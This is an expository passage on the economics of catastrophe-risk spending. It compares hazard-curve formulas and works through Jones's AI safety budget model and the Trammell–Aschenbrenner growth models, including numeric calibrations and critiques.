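# How catastrophe risk is assumed to fall with safety spending: functional forms in growth models

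## Hazard, safety spending and the value of one more dollar

Economists who study catastrophic risk often treat safety as something a society can buy. People give up some consumption to fund work that makes a disaster less likely, which improves their chance of having a future to enjoy. Over the past decade, a small literature has applied this idea to technologies that could end human civilization, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI), whose dangers include deliberate misuse and loss of human control. The practical question is how much to spend on safety.

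The value of one more dollar of safety spending depends on the *hazard curve*, a function from safety spending to risk. Nobody has measured this curve for AI, so each modeler assumes one, usually from a short list of formulas that are easy to work with. The best safety budget then depends on the chosen formula as well as on the size of the danger.

In these models, *safety spending* means any resources that a society withdraws from consumption or other uses to lower the risk. Economists usually state it as a share of GDP. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, include bans on risky production processes as well as services such as pandemic detection, since both reduce consumption.

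### Hazard and survival

The *hazard rate*, or hazard, is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the *cumulative hazard*, H. The probability of surviving the period is e^(−H), so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works through an example in which the hazard is 0.01 a month for twelve months. The cumulative hazard is then H = 0.12, so the chance of catastrophe by the end of the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if the catastrophe has not already happened.

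The difference between hazard and probability matters mainly when risk is high. Halving a cumulative hazard of 0.12 nearly halves the probability of catastrophe, from about 11 percent to about 6 percent. Halving a cumulative hazard of 1.386 reduces the probability only from 75 percent to 50 percent. A hazard rate can even exceed 1. At 1.2 a month, the chance of catastrophe within one month is about 70 percent.

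A constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year leaves a 37 percent chance of surviving a thousand years and almost no chance of surviving ten thousand. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out, long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard stays finite, so the hazard has to fall toward zero quickly enough. A hazard that declines in proportion to 1/t², where t is time, falls fast enough, but one that declines in proportion to 1/t does not, because its sum over time grows without limit.

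Some models replace the continuing hazard with a *one-time risk*, a single probability of catastrophe attached to a period. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) treats AI this way. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of perhaps five or ten years, and survivors do not face it again. This form suits a dangerous transition, but a danger that persists for as long as the technology exists is better modeled as a hazard. The symbol δ can stand for either.

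### The planner's problem

The simplest version of the budget decision, which Jones sets out, has one decision-maker who stands in for society. This planner has income y and divides it between consumption c and safety spending x. Consumption yields utility u(c) now. If the catastrophe does not come, the planner also enjoys the future, whose total utility is V; a discount factor β, slightly below one, converts that into today's terms. If the catastrophe does come, the future is worth zero. The problem is to

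maximize u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) β V, subject to c + x = y.

Consider moving one dollar from consumption to safety. The planner loses the utility that the dollar would have bought, which is the marginal utility of consumption, u′(c). In exchange, the risk falls by −δ′(x). This is the *marginal return*: the fall in risk bought by one more unit of spending. (The minus sign makes it a positive number, since δ slopes downward.) Each unit of survival probability is worth βV, so the gain is −δ′(x)βV. If the gain exceeds the loss, the dollar should move. At a best budget somewhere between zero and all of income, the two are equal:

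u′(c) = −δ′(x) β V.

Economists call this a first-order condition. A second version of it, in shares of income, is easier to put numbers into. Let s = x/y be the share of income that goes to safety, and let η be the *elasticity of risk*, the percentage fall in risk from one percent more safety spending:

η = −δ′(x) x / δ(x).

Multiply both sides of the first-order condition by x. The right side then contains −δ′(x)x, which by the definition of elasticity equals ηδ(x). Now divide both sides by u′(c)c. The left side becomes x/c, safety spending relative to consumption, which is the same thing as s/(1 − s). The result is

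s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV/(u′(c)c).

The ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the elasticity of risk, times the remaining risk, times the value of life relative to consumption. Dividing V by marginal utility converts it from utility into money, and then dividing by c expresses that money as a multiple of current consumption.

Economists have more data on the value of life than on the other factors. Jones takes the figure of about $10 million that American policymakers use for an average life, divides it by consumption per person of $56,000 a year, and gets a ratio of around 180. If, for illustration, the period is one year, the remaining risk is 1 percent and the elasticity is 0.02, the product is 0.02 × 0.01 × 180 = 0.036, and the best share of income to spend on safety is about 3.5 percent. With twice the elasticity, it is about 6.7 percent. A longer period lowers the ratio of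 180, because the denominator then includes more years of consumption. A planner who also cares about future generations adds their welfare to V, which raises the budget without changing the form of the condition.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), an earlier version of the paper with Trammell, has the same structure in a richer model. It allocates workers and scientists, where Jones allocates dollars. The best ratio of safety workers to consumption workers is again the elasticity times the hazard times the relative value of life, plus a correction because consumption itself raises the hazard. The correction makes the ratio higher, since moving a worker from consumption to safety lowers the risk both by adding safety work and by reducing consumption.

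### Why the slope at today's budget is not enough

The share condition holds at the best budget, so multiplying today's elasticity by today's risk may not give that budget. Risk falls as spending rises, and the elasticity can rise or fall depending on the curve. Today's slope is enough to decide whether one more dollar is worth spending, but not how much to spend in total.

Three made-up hazard curves illustrate the difficulty. All start at a risk of 1 percent with no spending, and the first dollars lower the risk at the same rate, half a percentage point for every 1 percent of GDP. The first curve declines exponentially toward zero. The second declines exponentially toward a *floor* of 0.5 percent, which no amount of spending removes. The third is inversely proportional to the square root of one plus spending, measured in percent of GDP. Someone who could observe only the effect of the first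 dollars could not tell the curves apart. At a budget of 5 percent of GDP, the remaining risk is 0.08 percent on the first curve, 0.50 percent on the second and 0.41 percent on the third. One more dollar then buys roughly ten times as much safety on the third curve as on the second, even though their remaining risks are close.

A single estimate is therefore not enough to choose among curves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner fit the elasticity in their model to one outside estimate of what a particular sum of money would achieve, and they acknowledge that this does not support the assumption that the elasticity is constant elsewhere on the curve.

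For AI, even the single estimates are judgments. Gan writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in units of hazard, and describes the numbers in the paper's own scenario as implications of a forecasting group's judgments. Jones writes that an elasticity of at least 0.01 "seems plausible". The catastrophe has never happened, so there is no record of how often it occurs at different levels of spending. Engineers can test whether a safeguard blocks a given attack, but inferring a change in the hazard from that result takes many further assumptions. The first is that blocking the attack prevents harm in practice, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review of risk management for general-purpose AI, found it "often uncertain how effective current measures are at preventing harms".

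### Bends, and the first dollar

The results below depend largely on two features of a hazard curve. The first is whether it is *convex*. A convex hazard curve flattens as spending rises, so each dollar buys no more safety than the one before. Economists call this diminishing returns when each dollar buys strictly less. Marginal utility rises as consumption gets scarcer, so the utility lost by spending another dollar on safety grows while the benefit shrinks. The two can therefore be equal at only one level of spending, which is the best budget.

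A non-convex curve has a stretch on which returns increase. The first dollars may achieve little until a system is complete; an alarm, for example, is of little use until staff are hired to answer it. Marginal benefit and marginal cost can then cross twice. The first-order condition holds at both crossings, but at the lower one the planner would do better by spending either slightly more or slightly less. The upper crossing may be the best budget, but the planner still has to compare it with spending nothing. A small change in the size of the danger can reverse the result of that comparison, and the best budget then jumps from zero to a large amount.

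Any curve must flatten somewhere, because risk cannot fall below zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if a tiny sacrifice of consumption removes a noticeable share of the risk, later sacrifices of the same size cannot all remove as much, because the risk would soon reach zero. They use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that giving up about 0.06 percent of consumption over a decade removes at least 5 percent of the risk. On that estimate, the curve must be convex over at least part of its range, and this would be true even if the spending were fifty times less effective. The argument is good, but it does not rule out increasing returns elsewhere on the curve.

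The other feature is the marginal return on the first dollar. If it is finite, the best budget can be zero. On a convex curve, this happens when u′(y) exceeds −δ′(0)βV, that is, when the first dollar is worth more as consumption than as safety. A best budget at a limit like zero is called a *corner solution*. If the first marginal return is infinite, some spending is worthwhile as long as the future has any value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an infinite first return a lower Inada condition on safety, after a standard assumption in growth theory. On a non-convex curve, the test at the first dollar can mislead, because spending a billion dollars may be worthwhile even if spending only one is not.

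### The usual formulas

The table lists the forms that recur in the literature. In each, x is safety spending, and the marginal return is the fall in risk per extra unit of x. One version of the power law measures spending by the safety share s.

| Form | Risk δ | Marginal return | Elasticity of risk | Limit at unlimited spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | δ₀e^(−αx) | αδ₀e^(−αx) | αx | 0 |
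| Exponential with floor | (1−φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx) | αφδ₀e^(−αx) | αxφe^(−αx) / (1−φ+φe^(−αx)) | (1−φ)δ₀ |
| Power law in spending | Kx^(−η) | ηKx^(−η−1) | η | 0 |
| Power law in the share consumed | δ₀(1−s)^b | bδ₀(1−s)^(b−1) | bs/(1−s) | 0, when s reaches 1 |
| Logistic | D/(1+e^(r(x−m))) | rδ(1−δ/D) | rx(1−δ/D) | 0 |

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, α measures how effective spending is, and φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove. K sets the scale of the power law in spending. The exponent b is the elasticity of risk with respect to the share of income consumed, and that curve is convex when b is above 1. On the logistic curve, D is the upper limit of the risk, m is the spending level at which returns peak, and r is the steepness.

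On an exponential curve, each halving of the risk costs the same amount. If $10 billion halves the risk, $20 billion leaves a quarter of it and $30 billion an eighth. On a power law in spending with an elasticity of 1, each halving requires doubling the whole budget, so reaching an eighth of the risk that remains at $10 billion takes a budget of $80 billion. The elasticity of the exponential form therefore grows with spending, while that of the power law stays constant. With a floor, the elasticity rises at first, then falls toward zero at large budgets as the removable part of the risk disappears. The logistic form, given b above 1, is the only non-convex one in the table. Its marginal returns rise until spending reaches m and fall after that, and far beyond m the curve is nearly exponential.

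The forms also differ in the return on the first dollar, and the choice of formula alone can rule out a budget of zero. The power law in spending has an infinite first marginal return, so a planner who faces it always spends something. It also implies an infinite risk when spending is zero. A hazard rate can be infinite in principle, but a one-time probability cannot, so a modeler who uses this form for a one-time risk has to alter it near zero. All the other curves in the table start with a finite return, so zero spending can be optimal. A modeler can change the behavior near zero separately from the rest of the curve. In an appendix, Trammell and Aschenbrenner modify their power law so that the first dollar has an infinite return, while the hazard keeps the same shape as before at very large safety shares.

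## Exponential decline to a floor: Jones's AI safety budget

Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much of GDP society should spend on making it safer. The paper's hazard curve is an exponential with a floor:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

Here x is spending per person and N is the number of people, so Nx is total spending. As before, δ₀ is the risk with no spending, α is the effectiveness of spending, and φ is the fraction of the risk that spending can remove, so the floor is (1 − φ)δ₀. The one-time danger comes after T years.

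Since α is hard to judge directly, Jones derives it from an easier question: if society spent a whole year's GDP on safety, what fraction of the removable risk would disappear? Call this fraction ξ. One year's GDP is 1/T of the income of a T-year period, so with N and income both scaled to 1, e^(−α/T) = 1 − ξ. Solving for α gives

α = −T ln(1 − ξ),

which is roughly ξT when ξ is small. The baseline has ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, so α is about 6.9. It also has δ₀ = 1 percent and φ = 0.5. A year's GDP then cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, and a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625 percent. The value of 0.5 for ξ is an assumption. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones listed the evidence on the effectiveness of safety spending among the open questions.

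The remaining parameters are more conventional. Marginal utility is c^(−2), so a dollar matters four times as much to someone whose consumption has halved. Jones starts with the same $10 million value of life, or about 180 years of consumption. He reduces it to $7.5 million because a 40-year-old with 40 years to live will have only 30 left when the danger comes. Discounting at 1 percent a year then lowers it to roughly 120 years of consumption.

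### Solving for the budget

Putting this curve's marginal return into the planner's first-order condition and rearranging gives

e^(αx) = αφδ₀ × βV/u′(c).

The curve is convex, so at most one budget satisfies this equation.

Let W be φδ₀βV/u′(y), the willingness to pay to eliminate all of the removable risk. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 1 percent × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. If marginal utility stayed constant, the best budget would be ln(αW)/α. Jones simplifies further by replacing e^(αx) with 1 + αx and α with ξT. As a share of income, the budget is then

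s ≈ W − 1/(ξT).

The second term lowers the budget to account for the limited effectiveness of spending. At the baseline it is 1/5, so the formula gives 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, or 40 percent of GDP, while the exact solution is 15.8 percent. The approximation is poor here because 1 + αx is far below the exponential at large budgets. At 40 percent of GDP, 1 + αx is 3.8 and the exponential is about 16. For a risk of 0.5 percent, the formula is closer, giving 10 percent of GDP compared with an exact 8.3 percent.

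The table shows how Jones's exact results change when one parameter at a time moves away from the baseline.

| Case | Best budget (% of GDP) | Remaining risk (%) | Elasticity of risk | Removable risk eliminated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | 0.275 | 66.6 |
| δ₀ = 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 0.207 | 43.8 |
| δ₀ = 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 0.268 | 80.0 |
| φ = 0.2 | 5.9 | 0.93 | 0.058 | 33.3 |
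| φ = 0.8 | 20.8 | 0.39 | 0.701 | 76.4 |
| ξ = 0.2 | 7.2 | 0.93 | 0.074 | 14.8 |
| ξ = 0.8 | 12.5 | 0.57 | 0.237 | 86.7 |
| Value of life $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 0.207 | 43.8 |
| Value of life $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 | 75.3 |
| T = 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78 | 0.209 | 44.3 |
| T = 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 | 0.277 | 75.7 |
| Some weight on future people | 29.5 | 0.56 | 0.234 | 87.0 |

In the last row, the planner also values a future population as large as today's. Jones counts each future life as worth twice an average remaining life today, because a newborn has more years ahead than a 40-year-old. Including these future lives triples V.

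The elasticities in the table are much higher than the 0.01 that Jones calls plausible before choosing a curve. With that elasticity, a risk of 1 percent and a value ratio of 180, the budget is roughly 1.8 percent of GDP. The July slides give the same 1.8 percent with different guesses, an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent. The economist Danial Lashkari, who discussed the paper at that month's meeting, compared the two approaches in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* An elasticity of 0.01 suggests spending around $1,000 per person, while the calibrated curve suggests 16 percent of $86,000, nearly fourteen times as much.

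### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

The recommended baseline budget is also hard to reconcile with the value of life it is based on. In his introduction, Jones estimates that people would be willing to pay $100,000 each to avoid a 1 percent risk, and suggests that this could justify spending 5 to 10 percent of income a year if the danger comes within ten to twenty years. Yet the baseline budget is 15.8 percent of income a year for ten years, and it removes only a third of the 1 percent risk.

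The discrepancy comes from a mismatch of units. In the formula for α, x is a share of ten years' income, so the risk falls by the effect of ten years of spending. But the value of life is 120 because it is measured in single years of consumption, and in ten-year blocks it would be 12. The first-order condition therefore includes the benefit of ten years of spending but the sacrifice of only one year.

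Matching the units means dividing the value of life by T. At the baseline, the first dollar of safety spending then buys about 42 cents' worth of risk reduction, so the best budget is zero. Safety spending is also worth less than it costs in a calculation without the model. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 at $10 million a life.

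The best budget is still large after this correction if the risk is higher. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect on the budget as dividing δ₀ by ten, so each ten-year row of the table gives the corrected budget for a risk ten times as large. The best budget is therefore 15.8 percent for a one-time risk of 10 percent, and 8.3 percent (the second row) for a risk of 5 percent. These risks are in line with a survey Jones cites, by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which more than 2,500 AI researchers gave a median estimate of existential risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

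### More effective spending can mean a smaller budget

In the table, the best budget rises from 7.2 to 15.8 percent of GDP as ξ goes from 0.2 to 0.5, then falls to 12.5 percent at ξ = 0.8. When spending is more effective, each early dollar removes more risk, which is a reason to spend more. But the removable risk also runs out sooner, which leaves less for later dollars to remove.

Differentiating the first-order condition with respect to α shows that the optimal budget rises with effectiveness while αx is below 1 and falls once αx is above 1. At αx = 1, spending eliminates 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of the removable risk. The baseline is just past this point, at 66.6 percent. With the other parameters at their baseline values, the optimal budget peaks at 15.9 percent of GDP, when ξ is about 0.47. At ξ = 0.99, where spending a single year's GDP would eliminate almost all the removable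 risk, the optimal budget falls to about 7 percent.

A low budget can therefore mean either that safety spending hardly works or that it works very well. At ξ = 0.2 the planner spends 7.2 percent of GDP and eliminates 15 percent of the removable risk; at ξ = 0.99 a slightly smaller budget eliminates about 96 percent. The approximation W − 1/(ξT) misses the downturn because raising ξ only shrinks the subtracted term, so the budget always rises. Matching the units moves the peak to a different value of ξ for any given risk, but the condition αx = 1 stays the same.

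### When the best budget is zero

Because the first dollar's return is finite, the best budget can be a corner solution at zero. Setting x to zero in the first-order condition shows that this happens when αW is below 1, or approximately when

ξT × W < 1.

At the baseline, Jones gets 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the threshold. If ξ or φ were one-fifth as large, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent. With the exact α in place of ξT, the threshold risk is about 0.24 percent. When the units match, T drops out of the condition because ten years of spending cost ten times as much as one year, and the threshold risk is about 2.4 percent.

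Above the threshold, the budget climbs steeply but never jumps, because the risk curve is convex. In the original units, it rises from zero at a risk of 0.24 percent to 8.3 percent of GDP at a risk of 0.5 percent. Jones also plots the parameter combinations that justify spending at least 0.5 percent of GDP, and reports that their boundary is almost the same as the one for spending anything.

Jones then solves the model 10 million times, drawing parameters uniformly at random: δ₀ from 0 to 2 percent, φ from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of life from $5 million to $15 million, and T from 5 to 20 years. In two further sets of runs, he adds the weight on future people described above or raises the upper limit of δ₀ to 10 percent.

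| Runs | Mean best budget (% of GDP) | Draws at zero (%) | Draws at 1% of GDP or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, risk up to 2% | 8.1 | 33.1 | 65.1 |
| Some weight on future people | 18.4 | 15.0 | 84.2 |
| Selfish, risk up to 10% | 20.7 | 12.8 | 86.5 |

Fewer than 2 percent of the draws in any set fall between zero and 1 percent of GDP. The mean of 8.1 percent therefore combines many draws at zero with others that average about 12 percent. The mean also averages the budgets of planners who each know how effective spending is, so it need not be the best budget for a planner who does not know.

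These runs have the same mismatch of units as the baseline. When the cost of every year is included, more than three quarters of the draws in the first set and about half of those in the third are at zero, by a rough calculation. The finding that spending at least 1 percent of GDP is worthwhile in most cases then no longer holds for risks of up to 2 percent.

### What the floor does

The equation for the best budget includes only the removable part of the risk, φδ₀, because the floor is a constant and doesn't affect the slope of the curve. A planner who faces a 1 percent risk, half of it removable, therefore spends as much as one who faces a 0.5 percent risk that is entirely removable. If someone becomes more pessimistic about AI only because they think the unremovable risk is higher, their best budget in this model stays the same.

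At the baseline budget, the floor lowers the elasticity from about 1.1 to 0.275 and raises the remaining risk from 0.17 percent to 0.67 percent. The share condition uses the product of the two, which is the same with or without the floor. An elasticity is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the risk it applies to.

Three of the results above come from the exponential part and would hold without a floor: the budget can be zero, it rises steeply above the threshold, and it falls when safety becomes very effective. Lowering φ reduces the budget only because it moves risk from the removable part to the floor while their total stays fixed.

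The floor drops out because society faces the danger only once. Survivors spend nothing more on safety and consume all their income from then on, so V, the value of the future, does not depend on the floor. If the same floor applied every decade, it would lower the chance of reaching each later decade, and V would be smaller.

### Replies and later versions

Jones's January 2025 draft and August 2025 slides use the same curve and baseline values. The paper is now a chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026), edited by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. The chapter's abstract changes the period of danger from "the next decade" to "the next decade or two" but still concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios.

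In *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier 2025), the comment that accompanies the chapter, the economist Judith Chevalier accepts that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, but doubts that governments value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. She compares AI safety with asteroid defense, using a generous figure of $3 billion for American spending, and estimates that this spending lowered the chance of losing the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million lives at stake, this implies a value of about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million in the model. At the lower value, even Jones's original calculation gives a budget of zero at the baseline.

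Chevalier's estimate also depends on an assumed hazard curve. She assumes constant returns, meaning that every dollar removed the same amount of risk. If returns diminished, the last dollar removed less risk than the average dollar, so justifying it requires a higher value of life. The estimate also reflects what governments have been willing to pay, which may be less than they should pay.

She also raises the problem of free-riding, since one country's safety spending protects everyone. Jones's planner avoids this problem by choosing spending for all N people at once. If a country with a tenth of those people acted alone, it would get a tenth of the return on each dollar it spent per person. At the baseline, this too makes the best budget zero in the original units.

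Other replies concern what the money would buy. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk also affect AI development, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice. The economist Joshua Gans goes further in *I think we will be ok* and argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow AI progress dramatically. If so, safety would also delay the benefits of AI, a loss the model leaves out because it holds future income fixed.

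A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, replying to the post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), asked how much risk reduction per dollar the paper assumed. The commenter also feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world worse off than spending nothing, because many people in the field already think that others' safety work increases the danger. An exponential decline rules this out because it assumes that more spending always lowers risk.

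Jones's later public statements put less weight on a precise budget. In an interview with Gilson (2026), he said he could not give the exact number, only that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". In a May 2026 talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), he called a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or $100 billion, easy to justify. If risk falls along a convex curve, the condition for justifying a budget that small is only slightly stricter than the condition for the first dollar to be worth spending. At the baseline effectiveness and value of life, with the units matched, the first dollar is worth spending only if the one-time risk is above about 2.4 percent.

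## Power laws: the Aschenbrenner and Trammell growth models

Jones's planner faces the danger once. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have built growth models in which the hazard continues year after year while society gets richer, and safety spending changes with income. Their hazard curves are power laws without a floor, so enough safety can push the hazard as close to zero as society likes. (In this section α and β are exponents, as in their papers, and not the effectiveness of spending and the discount factor of Jones's model.)

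### Consumption goods against safety goods

Aschenbrenner's first draft, from September 2019, which Aschenbrenner revised in 2020, has the hazard

δ = δ̄ C^ε H^(−β).

Here C is total consumption, H is the total output of safety goods, such as laboratory protection or better locks on nuclear weapons, and δ̄ is a scaling constant. The exponents are elasticities, so one percent more consumption raises the hazard by about ε percent, and one percent more safety output lowers it by about β percent. With β = 0.3, the value in Aschenbrenner's simulation, each halving of the hazard at a given level of consumption takes about ten times as much safety output.

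The model builds on *Life and Growth*, a 2016 paper by Jones, in which researchers can work either on ideas that raise consumption or on ideas that save lives. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and extra years of life become relatively more valuable, so research shifts toward saving lives. In Jones's model, mortality depends only on life-saving spending per person. Aschenbrenner makes consumption a source of danger too, because the technologies behind modern living standards also made nuclear war and engineered pandemics possible. He also uses totals instead of amounts per person, since the chance that an engineered virus escapes depends on how much hazardous biotechnology exists, regardless of population.

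The size of the economy matters because the hazard depends on total consumption and total safety output. If both double, the hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ε−β). When ε is larger than β, a bigger economy with the same ratio of consumption to safety output is more dangerous. With the simulation's values of ε = 0.4 and β = 0.3, each doubling raises the hazard by about 7 percent.

Aschenbrenner thinks ε is probably larger than β. The risk of self-destruction seems to have grown over the past century, even though the share of output spent on safety has probably risen from almost nothing. Under this equation, both trends can hold only if ε exceeds β. But the inference relies on impressions of the two trends, and Aschenbrenner found no good data on safety spending.

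### When catastrophe is unavoidable

If ε exceeds β and society keeps a fixed fraction of its workers and scientists on safety, the hazard grows exponentially and a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. A planner can do better by moving people into safety work, but once nearly everyone works on safety, further progress has to come from better safety technology.

Writing each total as population N times an amount per person shows where the limit lies:

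δ = δ̄ N^(ε−β) c^ε h^(−β).

Suppose that consumption per person, c, stays constant. Population growth at rate n then raises the hazard by (ε−β)n a year. In the growth model that Aschenbrenner uses, a larger population also means more researchers, so safety output per person, h, can grow at a rate of Rn, where R measures the long-run returns to research. This lowers the hazard by βRn a year. The hazard keeps rising whatever society does if (ε−β)n is greater than βRn, or

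ε/β > 1 + R.

Aschenbrenner takes a range for R of 0.5 to 2 from the economists Charles Jones and Paul Romer. Catastrophe is therefore unavoidable if ε is more than 1.5 to 3 times β, depending on R. He adds that evidence of sharply diminishing returns to research favors the lower end of the range. In his simulation, ε is 1.33 times β, which is not far below the lowest threshold of 1.5.

Ending population growth would not help, because safety technology would stop improving too and the hazard would stay at a constant positive level. Society could contain the hazard by letting consumption per person fall without limit, but eventually life would be worse than death.

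This result holds only if the exponents never change. But society could lower ε by replacing dangerous products with safer ones, and future safety technologies might be more effective than today's, which would raise β. So even precise measurements of both exponents today would not show whether people could avoid a catastrophe two centuries from now.

### A power law in the share consumed

The December 2024 version by Trammell and Aschenbrenner drops the choice between kinds of research. Potential consumption A, which they also call the technology level, grows at a constant rate g. The planner chooses the fraction x to consume, so C = Ax, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

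δ = δ̄ A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

A positive α means that better technology is more dangerous if society keeps consuming the same fraction of its potential. It corresponds to ε − β in the 2019 equation. The exponent β, written b in the earlier table of formulas, is the elasticity of the hazard with respect to the share consumed.

To see why β has to exceed α, replace x with C/A:

δ = δ̄ A^(α−β) C^β.

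If a society freezes its consumption and devotes all further growth to safety, its hazard falls over time only if β is greater than α. Otherwise, the hazard can fall only if consumption also falls, and survival would require consumption to shrink toward zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner regard that as another way of destroying civilization.

The other condition, that β exceeds 1, makes the curve convex, so safety spending has diminishing returns.

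### Why the hazard rises and then falls

Let marginal utility be C^(−γ), where γ is the curvature of utility. (Jones's AI model has γ = 2.) Let v be the expected discounted value of civilization's future. If the planner raises x by 1 percent, consumption rises by 1 percent, and the gain in utility is proportional to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). The hazard rises by β percent, and the expected loss is proportional to βδv. A planner who spends something on safety, but not everything, makes the two equal:

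C^(1−γ) = βδv, and therefore δ = C^(1−γ)/(βv).

At low levels of technology, people are poor and the future is worth little to the planner. Even at x = 1, the gain from consumption exceeds the loss from risk, so the planner spends nothing on safety and the hazard rises at rate αg. Growth then lowers the marginal utility of consumption and raises both the hazard and the value of the future. Eventually the gain and the loss become equal, and safety spending begins.

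If γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so v approaches a constant. Consumption keeps growing, so C^(1−γ) shrinks exponentially, and the hazard shrinks with it. Combining the condition above with the hazard equation shows that, in the long run, consumption grows at g(β−α)/(β+γ−1) and the hazard falls at γ − 1 times that rate. The cumulative hazard is therefore finite, so civilization has a positive chance of surviving indefinitely.

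If γ equals 1, utility is logarithmic and C^(1−γ) is always 1. Exponential growth in consumption then makes v rise in proportion to time, so the hazard falls only as 1/t, too slowly for its total over time to be finite. If γ is below 1, v eventually grows as fast as C^(1−γ), and the hazard settles at a positive constant. Survival on the planner's path is therefore possible only if γ is greater than 1.

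The threshold reflects what the planner wants. If β exceeds α, a society with any γ could survive by freezing consumption and spending all further growth on safety, but a planner with γ of 1 or less keeps finding extra consumption worth the danger. If γ is above 1, the planner eventually makes the future safe enough, even while discounting it heavily. Most macroeconomic estimates of γ are above 1.

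Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the rise and fall an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as countries get richer. Their hazard equation closely resembles the one for environmental damage in a 1998 model by the economist Nancy Stokey. In an appendix, they derive a similar path from a curve based on redundant safeguards.

They also simulate the model with γ = 1.5, α = 1, β = 2, a discount rate of 2 percent and growth of 2 percent a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers became possible. Year 75 represents today, when the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year. The hazard peaks at about 0.18 percent around year 100, and the probability of surviving from today onward is about 65 percent.

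Most of the remaining danger comes after the hazard peaks, because the hazard declines slowly. In the long run it falls by 0.4 percent a year, so halving it takes about 170 years. Consumption growth slows from 2 percent to 0.8 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose α and β partly to make the graph clear. The 65 percent illustrates how the model works and is not a forecast.

### Almost exponential in spending

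Although the 2019 and 2024 equations are both power laws, they make very different assumptions about spending. The 2019 hazard is a power law in safety output itself, with an elasticity of 0.3 at every budget. In the 2024 equation, the power law applies to the consumption that is left. If s is the share given up, x = 1 − s, and the hazard is proportional to

(1−s)^β = e^(β ln(1−s)) ≈ e^(−βs)

when s is small, because ln(1−s) is then close to −s. For small budgets, this is Jones's exponential curve without the floor. The table compares the two formulas for β = 2 and for β = 86.7, a value discussed below. It gives the percentage of the original hazard that remains at a fixed level of technology.

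| Consumption given up | (1−s)^2 | e^(−2s) | (1−s)^86.7 | e^(−86.7s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0 | 98.0 | 41.8 | 42.0 |
| 5% | 90.3 | 90.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 81.0 | 81.9 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 36.8 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |

With β = 2, the two formulas give nearly the same results for budgets of a few percent of GDP. The curves separate clearly only after society gives up a large part of its consumption, which happens in the long run of the model as x falls toward zero.

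The resemblance also explains the long period of zero spending. The 2024 curve, like Jones's, has a finite return on the first dollar, and optimal safety spending in the simulation stays at zero until the hazard peaks. Spending starts earlier on the 2019 curve, where the return on the first dollar is infinite. In Aschenbrenner's simulation, about 5 percent of workers are already in the safety sector today, while the hazard is still rising.

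Trammell and Aschenbrenner find the period of zero spending unappealing because safety efforts and the hazard have arguably risen together over the past century. Their modified curve multiplies the hazard by (1 − (1−x)^0.6)/x, which makes the marginal return to safety spending infinite at zero spending. With this curve, safety spending grows smoothly from the start while the hazard rises and later falls.

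### One estimate of β

Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate β from a figure in Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). Shulman and Thornley judge that $400 billion of well-targeted spending over a decade would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85 percent. That would leave at most 1 − 0.1/1.85, or 0.946, of the original risk.

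World consumption is about $72.5 trillion a year. With 2 percent growth and a 5 percent interest rate, ten years of it are worth about $626 trillion today. Spending $400 billion leaves a fraction 0.99936 of that, so 0.99936^β must be below 0.946, which gives

β > ln(0.946)/ln(0.99936) ≈ 86.7.

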